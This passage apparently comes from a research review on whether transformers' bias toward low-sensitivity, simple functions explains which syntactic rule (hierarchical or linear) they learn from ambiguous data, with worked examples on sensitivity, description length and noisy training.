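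Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs. With weights drawn at random from a wide range, transformers computed much less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 randomly labelled strings until the networks got every label right. Sensitivity rose gradually in both, but the transformers ended with much less sensitive functions.

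Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measure to images and text by making random changes to parts of the input. Transformers were again less sensitive than LSTMs and several other designs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, gave a theoretical reason. On long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only with weights so finely balanced that a small change to them ruins the fit. Their theory covers functions with a single output, such as a choice between two verb forms, and doesn't extend to tasks like question formation, where the output is a whole sentence.

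None of these studies compares the hierarchical and linear rules, but the calculation is short for subject-verb agreement. In the sentence below, each of the two nouns can be singular or plural, and the rule determines the verb's form.

| Sentence | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| "my zebra by the yaks ..." | swims | swim |
| Change the first noun: "my zebras by the yaks ..." | **swim** | swim |
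| Change the second noun: "my zebra by the yak ..." | swims | **swims** |

Bold marks an answer that differs from the one in the first row. Each rule's answer changes once, so each rule has a sensitivity of 1. The same is true for the other three combinations of singular and plural, so each rule's average sensitivity is also 1. A bias toward low sensitivity therefore does not favor either rule.

Average sensitivity is the same for all rules that depend only on the two nouns and fit the ambiguous data. Every such rule gives "swims" when both nouns are singular and "swim" when both are plural. Going from two singular nouns to two plural nouns, one noun at a time, therefore changes the verb exactly once, whichever noun changes first. So two of the steps between the four combinations change the verb. Each of these steps counts for the combinations at both ends, so the average is 4/4, or 1.

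One rule that fits, though linguists wouldn't propose it, makes the verb plural only if both nouns are plural. A more detailed measure favors this rule over the other two. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the inputs with zero sensitivity, meaning that no single change alters the output. They prove that for long enough inputs, a random transformer almost certainly computes a function with many inputs of low sensitivity. The both-plural rule has one input with zero sensitivity, the case where both nouns are singular. The other two rules have none, because each copies the number of one noun, so changing that noun's number always changes the verb's.

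Their work also shows that two versions of sensitivity can give different predictions about which functions are easier to learn. A function that copies the first value of a string has an average sensitivity of only 1, and the majority function's average grows with the square root of the string's length, so copying should be easier by this measure. Yet under the paper's assumptions, copying the first value is impossible to learn for long enough strings, while transformers reliably learn majority in practice. The theorem doesn't rule out learning grammatical agreement in short sentences, where transformers can learn both rules.

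A network that follows the both-plural rule would be right on the generalization set whenever the subject is singular and wrong whenever it is plural, so it would score about 50%. Ahuja and colleagues' deeper networks scored about 50% after training on 12 sentence types. Reporting accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects would be an easy way to check whether these networks had no preference or followed a third rule.

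Vasudeva and colleagues also propose using sensitivity to track progress during grokking. Sensitivity would be less useful for tracking a shift between the two agreement rules, since their average sensitivity is the same. Measuring it by changing words at random wouldn't solve this, because the changes would usually make a sentence ungrammatical, and neither rule gives an answer for ungrammatical sentences.

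### How quickly a network learns each rule

Marty and colleagues measure a rule's length by how quickly a particular learner picks it up. Their method, prequential coding, trains the network on a growing set of examples and records how well it predicts the next ones each time. The length of the final model *p*<sub>N</sub> is approximately

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

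where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model trained on the examples before the *i*th. The sum is the extra cost of predicting answers before the network has fully learned the rule. Suppose a network's extra costs on five successive examples are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 bits for one rule and 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 bits for another. The first rule then takes 3.5 bits and the second 6.5, so the first is simpler for this network. A different architecture could reverse the order.

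Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a similar sum, but they first trained the network on the ambiguous examples, so their measure already reflected the network's choice. Marty and colleagues avoid this by measuring each feature separately. Their digit images had three features that predicted the correct label: the digit's shape, its color and a small watermark. To measure one feature, they shuffled the other two so that those no longer predicted the label.

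They then predicted how many training images a network would need before it switched from one clue to another. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976 across settings. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they can use two clues at once. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that description length, measured on the network itself, can predict what it learns from ambiguous data.

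Larger training sets had an effect in those experiments because one clue usually predicted the labels better than the other. The hierarchical and linear rules predict ambiguous questions equally well, so adding more of these questions can't favor either rule. Adding more statements can favor one, but only if networks that learn different rules for questions also predict statements in different ways.

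Researchers could measure the difference in length between the rules by adding a few unambiguous questions to the training data. If the linear rule is shorter by *K* bits, and each question that contradicts it adds *d* bits to its description of the data, then the hierarchical description becomes shorter after *K*/*d* such questions. With invented values of 200 bits for *K* and 4 bits for *d*, the network should switch to the hierarchical rule after 50 questions. Ahuja and colleagues got a network to follow the hierarchical rule by adding 10,000 hierarchical examples, but they didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

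No one has applied Marty and colleagues' method to the two rules. Researchers could train one set of networks on questions that fit only the hierarchical rule and another on questions that fit only the linear rule. They would compare the lengths of the two rules in a plain transformer and a stack transformer before training both designs on ambiguous questions. If architecture affects which rule a network learns by changing how simple each rule is, the stack should shorten the hierarchical rule relative to the linear one, and by more for questions than for tense.

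The result might depend on how long each network trains. The linear rule could look simpler after 10,000 steps and the hierarchical one after 300,000. The researchers would therefore have to choose the number of steps in advance and train on the ambiguous data for the same number.

### When simplicity helps and when it harms

Recent experiments outside syntax help show when transformers' preference for simple functions is useful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on bit strings with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean strings. On tasks such as finding the majority value of five particular bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

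On many randomly chosen functions, though, the transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible and still failed on clean data. Noise can make a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the correct answer is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. When the noisy input is 111, the original bits were all 1 with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The best guess is therefore 0 even for 111, so the best rule for the noisy data is to always answer 0. That simpler rule is wrong on a clean 111.

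Paren found a similar trade-off when comparing transformers with plain feedforward networks on noisy parity problems. The transformers handled noise better but had difficulty learning complex features, even highly predictive ones. The feedforward networks handled noise worse but learned complex features more easily, and they kept improving with more data. The comparison isn't a clean test of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and only the transformers used weight decay and dropout.

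Paren also found that giving transformers more distinct examples could lower their final accuracy when the number of training steps was fixed. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, so the cause was too little training rather than a preference for a simpler rule. Longer training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Similarly, a network that follows the linear rule of syntax after a short run may not have learned the hierarchical one yet.

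The standard question and tense data contain no noise, and both rules fit them perfectly, so a preference for simplicity helps only if the hierarchical rule is the simpler one for that network. Adding a helpful bias by hand has had limited success on more natural text. In their study of the poverty of the stimulus, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on a child-scale amount of language and tried several biases suggested by research on human cognition. One combined a preference for nearby words with earlier training on nested brackets. The biases generally improved the networks' knowledge of syntax, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to tests of choosing a rule from ambiguous evidence. Different biases helped with different constructions, much as DuSell and Cotterell's stack helped more with questions than with tense.
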